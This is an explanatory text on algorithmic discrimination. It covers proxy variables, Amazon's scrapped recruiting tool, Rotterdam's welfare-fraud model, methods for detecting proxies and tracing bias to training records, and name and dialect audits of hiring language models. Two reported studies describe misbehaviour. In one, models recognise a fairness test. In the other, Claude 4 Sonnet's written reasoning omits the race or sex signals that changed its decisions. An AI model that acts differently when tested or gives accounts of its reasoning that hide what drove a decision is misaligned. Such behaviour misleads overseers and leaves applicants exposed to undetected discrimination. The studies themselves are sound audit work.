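A model trained on records of unfair decisions will tend to repeat them, even if its target variable is sensible. It can do so even after the developer has deleted sex or race from the data, because other variables can act as proxies. Amazon seems to have run into both problems with an experimental recruiting tool, and reporters found signs of both in a model that the city of Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations.

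### Why deleting the trait is not enough

Suppose an employer trains a model on the records of 100 men and 100 women who applied for a job. The two groups were equally good, but managers hired 50 of the men and 20 of the women. The developer deletes the sex column, which leaves two facts from each CV. Sixty of the women and none of the men belong to a women's society, and 70 of the men and 30 of the women use the verb "executed". Among applicants of the same sex, neither fact affected who got the job.

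The model uses past applicants with the same inputs to estimate an applicant's chance of being hired, and recommends anyone whose chance is at least one in three. The table shows the result when the model has a single input.

| The model's only input | Estimated chance of being hired | Men recommended | Women recommended | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% for men, 20% for women | 100 | 0 | 0 |
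| Women's society | 20% for members, 41% for others | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| "Executed" | 41% with the verb, 29% without | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |

The managers hired 12 of the 60 society members, or 20%, and 58 of the 140 other applicants (50 men and 8 women), or 41%. Deleting sex from the data therefore helps only the women whose CVs look like men's, and the selection ratio of women to men is still 20 to 50, the same as the managers'. If the developer notices the society and deletes that too, the model uses the verb instead and the ratio hardly changes.

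Skewed records and proxies do damage only in combination. If the managers had hired half the applicants of each sex, society members and everyone else would have had the same 50% chance, and the proxies would have been harmless. Even with unfair records, the model could not have scored women lower if no input had been linked to sex. A developer can try to fix either fault, but a CV usually contains too many possible proxies to remove one at a time.

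### Amazon's recruiting tool

Nearly everything publicly known about Amazon's tool comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five anonymous sources who knew the project. They said a team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years. The models took account of some 50,000 terms.

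By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing a programming language, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

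Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but according to Dastin's sources, the models could still have sorted people in other discriminatory ways. Nobody could have judged each of the 50,000 terms by eye, and few people would have suspected "captured".

Amazon ended the project because of poor performance as well as bias. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Many of the failures that Raji and colleagues collected also involved systems that were bad at their stated tasks.

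Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new staff but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Dastin did not identify anyone who was denied a job because of the tool.

Amazon has not published the models, the size of the penalty for "women's", or the share of men and women recommended. The report does not name the target variable either, which makes the cause uncertain. Dastin attributes the bias to most of the CVs coming from men, but a shortage of women's CVs would mainly make predictions about women less reliable. To score women lower, the models must also have learned that women did worse in the past, or have given higher scores to people who resembled earlier applicants or employees. These faults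 would need different repairs, and outsiders cannot tell which one Amazon had.

### Rotterdam's model and how reporters got it

Far more is public about Rotterdam, which pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 the city began using a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank them by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year it investigated roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest-scoring people. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home, going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to reduced benefits or large repayments.

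Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and the number of emails they had sent the city. Race and place of birth were not among them, but about 20 inputs concerned language, such as whether the person had met the legal requirement to learn Dutch. Another 54 came from caseworkers' judgements. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the system converted written comments to a 1 if the caseworker had entered anything and a 0 if not. The comment "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results".

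The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated before, about half of whom had broken a rule. The software used this data to build 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to a number. Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions each. The city used gradient boosting, a method that builds the trees one after another, with each new tree correcting some of the earlier ones' errors. The software then adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because men and women can go down different branches, the same fact may raise one person's score and lower another's.

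The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to obtain a welfare surveillance system. It sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code, according to the newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city handed over the model itself when faced with a possible court case.

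Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each input. The reporters found the real records, without names, in the page's source code. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public learned how the model worked six years after the city started using it and two years after the city stopped.

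### Who got higher scores

Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes two tests. The first compared the scores of groups of real people in the training data, such as men and women, to see which groups the model flagged most. The second measured how much of that difference came from the trait itself. The reporters made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone in one to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. They counted a person as flagged if their score was in the range of the highest 10% in the training data.

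The results for parents show why both tests are useful. About 17% of parents scored above the threshold that 10% of all people in the data exceeded. When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, only about 11% of people exceeded it. Most of the disparity therefore came from other inputs correlated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

The second test showed a larger effect of sex than the first. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's among the real people, but almost 0.02 higher when the reporters changed only sex. Other differences between the men and women had hidden part of the penalty. Sex was one of the 315 inputs, so the model could use it directly rather than through a proxy.

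Language had a stronger effect. With every measure of Dutch set to poor, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as with every measure set to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high-risk because of their language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Poor Dutch is an imperfect proxy for origin, since some people born in Rotterdam also read and write it badly, but people with a non-Western migration background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits nationally. One input recorded each person's language as a number. About half the people had a 0, which was associated with higher scores, and the city did not know what the 0 meant.

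Age had the largest effect, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with the young scored highest. Real people who were struggling financially were more than twice as likely to be flagged as those who were not.

The reporters also changed several inputs together, because the effects could combine. WIRED starts with a typical 30-year-old man who ranks 16,815th on a list of 30,000, where people ranked above about 27,000 risk an investigation. Changing his sex to female raises the rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children raises it by another 2,134, a recent separation after a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959. The resulting hypothetical single mother ranks at about 28,700. These ranks are estimates, because Lighthouse Reports had no list of real scores for the whole city and generated one from the real scores' average and spread. A migrant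 mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

Changing inputs by hand can create impossible people, such as someone with no children and three sons. The reporters found more than 130 rules linking one input to another and changed linked inputs together. They also repeated the tests on artificial records with similar statistics and mostly got similar results. Some of the altered people must still have been unusual, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler, and the model's scores for them are weak evidence of how it scores real people.

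### Accuracy

Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks in the city found a breach in about 21% of cases. If the evaluation measured accuracy the same way, checks on people the model flagged would find a breach in about 32% of cases, and about two-thirds of those people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who looked at the city's accuracy chart for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is harsher than the city's figure, which implies a modest improvement, but it is hard to see how such an improvement could justify searching people's homes.

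The target variable made the task harder because it combined honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in one category. Rotterdam told WIRED that many breaches come from a law that requires people to report small life changes immediately, under a procedure that many do not understand. A person who reads Dutch badly may well make more of these mistakes. The model's prediction of a breach would then be correct, but it would not be evidence of fraud. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to find such changes early and correct the payments. Honest mistakes belong in the target for that purpose, though a letter in the person's own language might achieve it better than an investigation.

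### Outcomes known only for people under investigation

The model's training data had a more basic problem. The city knew whether someone had broken the rules only if it had investigated them, and it had not chosen those people at random. This is called the selective-label problem. Let *Y* = 1 mean that a person has broken a rule, *X* the person's inputs, and *S* = 1 that the city investigated. The city wanted to estimate

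P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

but its records could show only

P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *S* = 1).

The two are equal if, among people with the same inputs, the choice of whom to investigate was unrelated to who had broken the rules. A random check meets that condition, but a tip from a neighbour usually does not, because the neighbour may know something that is not in the file.

Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. The city checks 100 men at random and finds 20 breaches. It checks 100 women after tips, which are right half the time, and finds 50. Every record is correct, but a model trained on them would put women's risk at 50% and men's at 20%.

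Rotterdam's data came from random checks, anonymous tips and "theme" investigations of a whole category of people, such as all the men in one postcode area. Half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks, so the non-random selection clearly raised the overall rate. The city would not reveal how it had selected each person, so it is unknown whether the selection made women or migrants look riskier than they were.

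Investigating a group more often does not by itself raise its apparent risk in data like Rotterdam's. If the city checked 200 women at random instead of 100, it would find about 40 breaches instead of 20, and the rate would still be 20%. But if the developer counted everyone the city had not investigated as innocent, a group that officials investigated twice as often would seem to break the rules twice as often.

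The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. If half of the 52 had broken a rule, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 36% to 64%, so the data could hardly support any firm conclusion about the youngest recipients. This shortage doesn't explain the whole effect of age, since scores kept falling with age among older people too.

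The best check would use only the random investigations, as the study of tax audits did. Rotterdam could have used them to compare the model's error rates for men and women, or for people with good and poor Dutch. The reporters asked for the outcomes, but the city refused to release them, so the reporters could show that the model gave some groups higher scores but not that it wrongly flagged innocent people from those groups more often.

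### The city's response

Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model flagged people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often. The city said it never ran that script but did run similar tests, which found some groups over-represented. It changed the set of inputs four times and removed some proxies for ethnicity after a critical outside audit, but others remained. In 2021 a city councillor, Richard Moti, insisted there was "no bias in both the input and ...". The city suspended the model the same year.

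When Lighthouse Reports presented its results, Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background and that such a model could never be entirely free of bias. Rotterdam was still working on a replacement at the time but later abandoned that plan, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines*, while Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model.

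### Predicting the trait from the other inputs

Amazon and Rotterdam both removed proxies that people had noticed. A more systematic way to find proxies is to train a separate model to predict the protected trait from the main model's inputs. A developer can do this before training the main model, but needs to know the trait for a sample of people.

In the hiring example, guessing "woman" for every society member and "man" for everyone else would be right for 160 of the 200 applicants, compared with about 100 by chance. Guessing from the verb would be right for 140. If no method could beat chance, the inputs would contain no information about sex, and no model that used them could treat men and women differently on average. But a simple model's failure to beat chance doesn't prove that the inputs contain no such information, because it can miss a proxy that consists of several inputs together.

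Being able to guess sex from a model's inputs is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. The verb predicted sex less accurately than the society did, yet it produced almost the same disparity. If the managers had hired fairly, the guesses would have been just as accurate, but the proxies would have done no harm. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) points out that banning inputs that together predict a trait would also rule out most machine learning models.

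### Proxy use as association plus influence

Datta and colleagues therefore examine the model's internal calculations. They define a model as using a proxy if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with the trait and also influences the decision.

They illustrate this with a bank that knows applicants' postcodes but not their race. Two postcodes are mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white areas, it uses postcode as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white area and one Black area, it does not, although it could still infer most applicants' race from their postcodes. In a third case, the bank hides its use of the proxy by favouring the white areas but also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably refuse. Its offers can then look unrelated to race in a test of selection rates, but a test of the calculation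 would find the proxy because one step still separates white areas from Black ones and affects who gets an offer.

For a step with result *X* and a trait *Z*, the association is

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*).

*H*(*X*, *Z*) is the total uncertainty about *X* and *Z* together, and *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains when we know *Z*. The measure is 0 if *X* and *Z* are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It accounts for how well each predicts the other so that it does not flag the second bank, where knowing someone's race doesn't help predict whether they live in an area where the bank lends.

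The tester measures influence by replacing the step's result for one person with another randomly chosen person's, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the decision changes. A step counts as proxy use if its association is at least ε and its influence is at least δ, where the tester sets both thresholds.

In the hiring example, society membership has an association of 0.27 with sex and an influence of 0.42, while the verb has an association of only 0.06 and an influence of 0.50. A tester who set the association cut-off, ε, at 0.1 would flag society membership but miss the verb, which did nearly as much harm. The cut-offs therefore need to be low, which means the tester has to check more steps that turn out to be harmless.

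The researchers' software checks every step in the model against both cut-offs. They tried it on a decision tree that predicted high incomes from US census data without the sex column. It flagged the tree's first question, about relationship status, because "husband" and "wife" were among the possible answers. The software can also repair a model by replacing part of it with a constant, choosing the part whose replacement reduces accuracy the least. A person still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a model of Japanese credit decisions, for instance, unemployment was linked to sex, but a lender might have a good reason to consider it.

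The method needs the model's full workings and a dataset that includes the protected trait. It was not practical for large neural networks when Datta and colleagues wrote, and it can miss many proxies that are each weak but strong in combination. That could happen with Rotterdam's 20 or so language inputs, which are spread over 500 trees. The reporters avoided the problem by changing all of those inputs together.

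Lists of "important" inputs, which many developers use to explain a model, can mislead for a similar reason. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes "correlation laundering", in which proxies take over the importance that would otherwise go to the protected trait. Sex may then appear to matter little while the model uses a neutral-looking input in its place. The survey adds that common methods of this kind only query a model's outputs, so they cannot reveal whether a company has supplied the same model it uses on the public.

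### Tracing a disparity to the training records

Finding a proxy does not explain why the model learned to use it. For that, the developer has to go back to the records. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, present a tool called Gopher that looks for groups of training records whose removal would reduce the disparity. If *F* is the disparity of the original model and *F*′ the disparity after retraining without the group, the group's responsibility is

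*R* = (*F* − *F*′) / *F*.

For example, if the gap in selection rates falls from 20 percentage points to 9, *R* is 0.55. Gopher searches only for groups that a short description can cover, such as "women aged 45 or over", because a list of several hundred records would be hard to interpret. It ranks these groups by responsibility relative to size. Retraining for every group would take too long, so Gopher estimates the effect of most removals mathematically.

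In a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, a model favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training records and accounted for 55% of the disparity. In the census data on incomes, the researchers traced much of the gap between men and women to a collection error. Married people were listed with their household's income, and more of the men in the data were married. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, eliminated almost all of the disparity. But Gopher's list of top explanations omitted this group because the ranking favours small groups, so a developer who read only the list could have overlooked the main cause.

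Gopher needs the training data, the training method, and test data that include the protected trait. Its estimates were poor for neural networks, and they get worse as the group of records gets larger. A high responsibility score doesn't prove that the records are wrong. Pradhan and colleagues note that deleting all the data would leave a perfectly unbiased model that guesses at random.

The original tool's mathematics does not work for decision trees, so it could not have handled Rotterdam's model. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) extends the approach to random forests, which combine many separately built trees. It uses machine unlearning, which updates a model as if it had never been trained on certain records. Boosted trees like Rotterdam's are harder to update this way, because each tree depends on the ones before it and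 removing a record can change them all.

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) describes a method that starts from a few cases an expert has checked. The software looks for the smallest set of changes to the recorded outcomes that would make a retrained model agree with the expert on those cases, then flags the changed records for a person to inspect. In one test, the researchers used 40 trusted cases to search 1,000 census records, 218 of which had outcomes they treated as wrong. Their method found the errors more reliably than three other methods. But they had counted an outcome as wrong if it disagreed with a model trained only on men, so the test measures how well the method finds a known pattern of errors rather than real discrimination.

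The model's prediction can also differ from a trusted case when every record is correct. Zhang and colleagues give as examples a model that is too simple, one that fits its training examples too closely, and one trained on too few cases of that kind. The software would then flag correct records as errors. This would be an obvious risk with Rotterdam's 52 young people. It would also be a risk with the women investigated after tips, because their records were all true but the way the city had chosen them was flawed.

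*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes a method that builds altered versions of the training data to test whether biased outcome labels could have affected the prediction for a particular person. This may be more useful to someone challenging a decision than a fairness measure averaged over thousands of people, but it does not measure how fair the model is overall.

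Sometimes the cause of discrimination is a property of the whole dataset rather than a small group of records. *DataExposer* (Galhotra, Fariha and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a shop whose discount model is biased against Black customers and women, even though its developer has deleted race and sex. The bias could arise because race is correlated with postcode and men buy more of the expensive products. The paper's tool compares data on which a system works properly with data on which it fails, changes one differing property at a time, and runs the system again to see whether the fault disappears. It can test only the kinds of properties that someone has thought to include. To find a selection problem like Rotterdam's, a developer would need to know how each investigation began.

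## Changing one trait at a time in hiring software and language models

The reporters ran a paired test when they changed only the sex of the people in Rotterdam's data and scored them again. Economists had long used the same method on human employers. In the best-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs that had either White-sounding or Black-sounding names. The White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). A later experiment with more than 83,000 applications found a gap of 2.1 points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

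An employer who received the same CV twice under different names would notice, so researchers who test employers for discrimination have to vary the CVs and send thousands of them. Researchers who test software can submit the same CV twice and change only the name.

### Counting changed decisions with Themis

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, automated the paired test with a procedure called Themis. The tester supplies the program, a list of its inputs and their permitted values, and the trait to test.

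1. It makes up a random applicant and records the program's decision.
2. It changes the trait to each of its other values in turn, leaving everything else alone, until the decision changes or the values run out.
3. If the decision changed, it counts the applicant.
4. It repeats these steps until the estimate is precise enough.

The causal discrimination score is the share of applicants for whom the program's answer changes when only the trait changes. Themis computes the margin of error as it runs, using the same formula used for the error rates in face analysis, and stops once the margin falls below the tester's limit. The tester doesn't need to know which decisions were right, because the test only checks whether the program's two answers match.

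The score can reveal discrimination that selection rates hide. Imagine a program that screens applicants for technical and care jobs and requires these years of experience:

| | Technical jobs | Care jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3 | 5 |
| Women | 5 | 3 |

If applicants have anywhere from 0 to 9 years of experience, all equally common, the program accepts 70% of the men who want technical jobs and 50% of those who want care jobs. If equal numbers apply for each, it accepts 60% of men and, by the same arithmetic, 60% of women, so the selection ratio is a perfect 1. But the 20% of applicants with three or four years of experience would all get a different decision if they were of the other sex, so the causal discrimination score is 20%. Themis would need about 246 random applicants to estimate this score to within 5 percentage points.

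Galhotra and colleagues tried Themis on 20 programs that predicted income or creditworthiness, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One was a decision tree whose designers had tried to make it fair to both sexes. It gave men and women favourable decisions at rates only half a percentage point apart, but changing a person's sex changed the decision for 11% of people, and changing their race changed it for 38%.

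The causal score does not show which group is worse off. It counts a person if any alternative value changes the decision, so it tends to rise with the number of alternatives. In another program, changing race alone almost never changed the decision, but some combination of race and country of birth did for 98% of people. Small scores are also only approximate. One program has a published gap between the sexes of 8.9% and a causal score of 7.2%, although the true causal score can never be smaller than the gap.

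### Names on CVs

Themis was built for programs with a fixed list of inputs. Employers can now give a whole CV to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and ask whether to interview the applicant. A tester can still change the name at the top of the CV.

In an early study, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) changed the first names on CVs and tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. Keita and colleagues report that these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Many later tests, mostly of models that answer questions, have found a preference for women.

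The clearest comparison across models comes from Gao and colleagues, who took 6,006 real US job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was typically White or typically Black. In the prompt, the written instruction to the model, the researchers told it to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. Fourteen models judged all 24,024 pairs.

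Only the pairs that got two different answers say anything about the gap. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 1,396 of these. The White name got the only "yes" in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a split:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

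| Model | White minus Black callback rate | Male minus female callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.1 points | +1.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 | +0.1 |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names or men. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.0 points, in a small Llama model from Meta, and the largest in favour of women was 5.8 points, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, though GPT-3.5 is their only older model.

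Other studies have found similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites one test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and another in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), Törnberg put different names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about each person. Every model rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names.

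Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further on examples of good answers or on human ratings, and they could easily notice it rating Lakisha lower than Emily. The models' other answers fit this explanation, since 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, even while rating them as more hireable. The explanation remains a guess, because the developers have not said what they trained the models to do about names.

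The direction of these gaps should not reassure an employer that uses one of the newer models, because preferring an applicant for having a Black name is disparate treatment of the White applicant, just as the reverse would be.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because testers ask different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV and rated her as better qualified, but recommended paying her less, with some models offering her about 89 cents for each dollar they offered him. Testers would have found a bias against men if they had asked only about hiring, but a bias against women if they had asked only about pay.

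Keita and colleagues also found a pay gap. They took 2,484 CVs without names and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

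The CVs in that comparison differed in more than the name. The researchers had used words such as "empathetic" in the women's CVs and "decisive" in the men's, reasoning that people often describe women and men this way. They therefore varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the adjectives for 300 CVs. With the adjectives held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the expert's role. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the adjectives, which a real applicant could change.

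The form of the question might also matter. Earlier research on charitable aid had suggested that the same model could favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalise some of them when ranking several side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested this with 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and changed only the names. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applicants in groups of four.

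They found no reversal. None of the 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the callback rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Black names were rated 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference too small to rule out chance after the correction.

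List order affected the rankings at least as much as any name did. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of race, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In an audit that always listed the White candidate first, this advantage could look like racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points. But in that part of the test, the Black and White names were on different applications, and the applications with Black names were weaker. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

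Another difficulty is that the models can recognize a test. Given four identical applications under names from four ethnic groups, they ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. The ties may just reflect the identical qualifications rather than a hidden preference, since the models also tied every set of identical applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The researchers got informative rankings by giving the candidates different qualifications and rotating the names among them, which made the test much harder to spot.

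Some differences between studies' results come from the measure they use. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested pools in which every candidate had the same name, then replaced that name with another in every profile. This could not give any candidate an advantage over the others, yet in pools of 50 the top-ranked candidate changed 46% of the time. Frequent changes in ranking therefore show that the ranking depends partly on something irrelevant, which is a fault in itself, but they do not prove that a group is worse off.

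### Realistic instructions and a correction inside the model

Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts short. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, give a reason to doubt that results from such prompts carry over to real employers. They first gave models a simple screening task and told them not to discriminate. With this prompt, all the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, treated Black and White candidates almost equally.

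The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, interview rates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 6 to 9 percentage points between Black and White candidates. In Mistral Small, a model whose internal workings are public, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the parts of Meta's page about people from all backgrounds were causing the gap, but it persisted when they removed those parts.

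Other changes had effects that nobody could have predicted from the first result. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the signal of race or sex changed. Neither race nor sex appeared in the model's written reasoning. An employer that checks a sample of explanations for prejudice could therefore find nothing wrong with a system that fails a paired test.

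Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to correct the models from the inside. At each step of its calculation, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about White people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* that stands for race in the model's calculations. They also computed the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a new CV, the correction replaces each list *v* with

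*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction. If texts about one group average 4 on this scale and texts about the other average 2, the midpoint is 3. A CV at 3.8 and a CV at 2.1 both move to 3, and the rest of the calculation can no longer tell them apart by that route. The researchers did the same for sex.

The correction cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. The directions came from simple invented scenarios, but they also worked on real CVs from applicants in information technology, even when the names were gone and the only sign of race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. Most models did only slightly worse on a test of general knowledge after the correction, with scores falling by between 0.1 and 3.7 points across all models.

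An employer that rents a closed model cannot make this repair, because the repair requires access to the model's internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and two sexes, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. They show convincingly that a clean result under one prompt is weak evidence of a clean result under another. It is less clear whether the newest models would still fail under realistic prompts, because the studies that found small or no gaps in those models used short prompts.

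### Dialect

A name is an obvious signal of race, and developers have had years to work on it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested a less obvious signal, dialect, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They borrowed the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers.

The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English. In one set of 2,019 pairs, the two texts had the same meaning. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" was paired with "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". These prompts never mentioned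 race. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans.

The two methods gave opposite results in the newest models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked directly, these models associated African Americans only with favourable words, such as "brilliant", but the words they associated most strongly with the dialect were all unfavourable. Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than anything Americans had said about African Americans in surveys going back to 1933.

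The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 69% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 28% of the time for African American English and 23% for standard English. The association is therefore strong enough to change a model's answer, but these rates don't predict the outcomes of real trials, because no court decides cases this way.

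Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose developer had added training on human ratings. This training made the answers to direct questions much more favourable but barely changed the associations with dialect. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

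Newer models have the same problem. Törnberg gave 19 of them pairs of introductions with the same content, one in each dialect. All 19 rated the writers as less hireable when they used African American English, by 31 points on average. The test used only 15 pairs, all written for the purpose, but a gap of that size in every model is unlikely to come from a few odd texts. The same models rated people with Black names as more hireable, so an auditor who changed only names would have concluded that the models favoured Black applicants.

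Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the ratings of the two dialects was larger when the model saw both versions together than when it rated them separately. That is worrying for hiring, where software often ranks applicants against each other. Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the gap further, which the researchers present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, with no text to judge, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect of a text that the model was already rating. A developer may have trained a model to speak well of a group without affecting how it grades that group's writing.

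Few people write a CV in dialect, so these results matter most for software that reads cover letters, chat messages or social media posts.

### What a name stands for

A name can suggest a person's race, but also how much money and education their family had. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their test cannot separate race from class. If software rejects an applicant named Lakisha because the name suggests a poor family, a critic could say the test has found class prejudice.

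Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each combination of sex and ethnic group. This prevents a few unusual names from deciding the result, but one group's names may still sound poorer on average. A better check would be to add White names that are common in poor families and see whether they get the same penalty. The answer may not matter much to the applicant, because a name that suggests both race and class is a proxy, and a penalty for it falls mainly on Black people whatever the software has learned to associate with it. The employer would still have to justify that penalty under disparate impact law.

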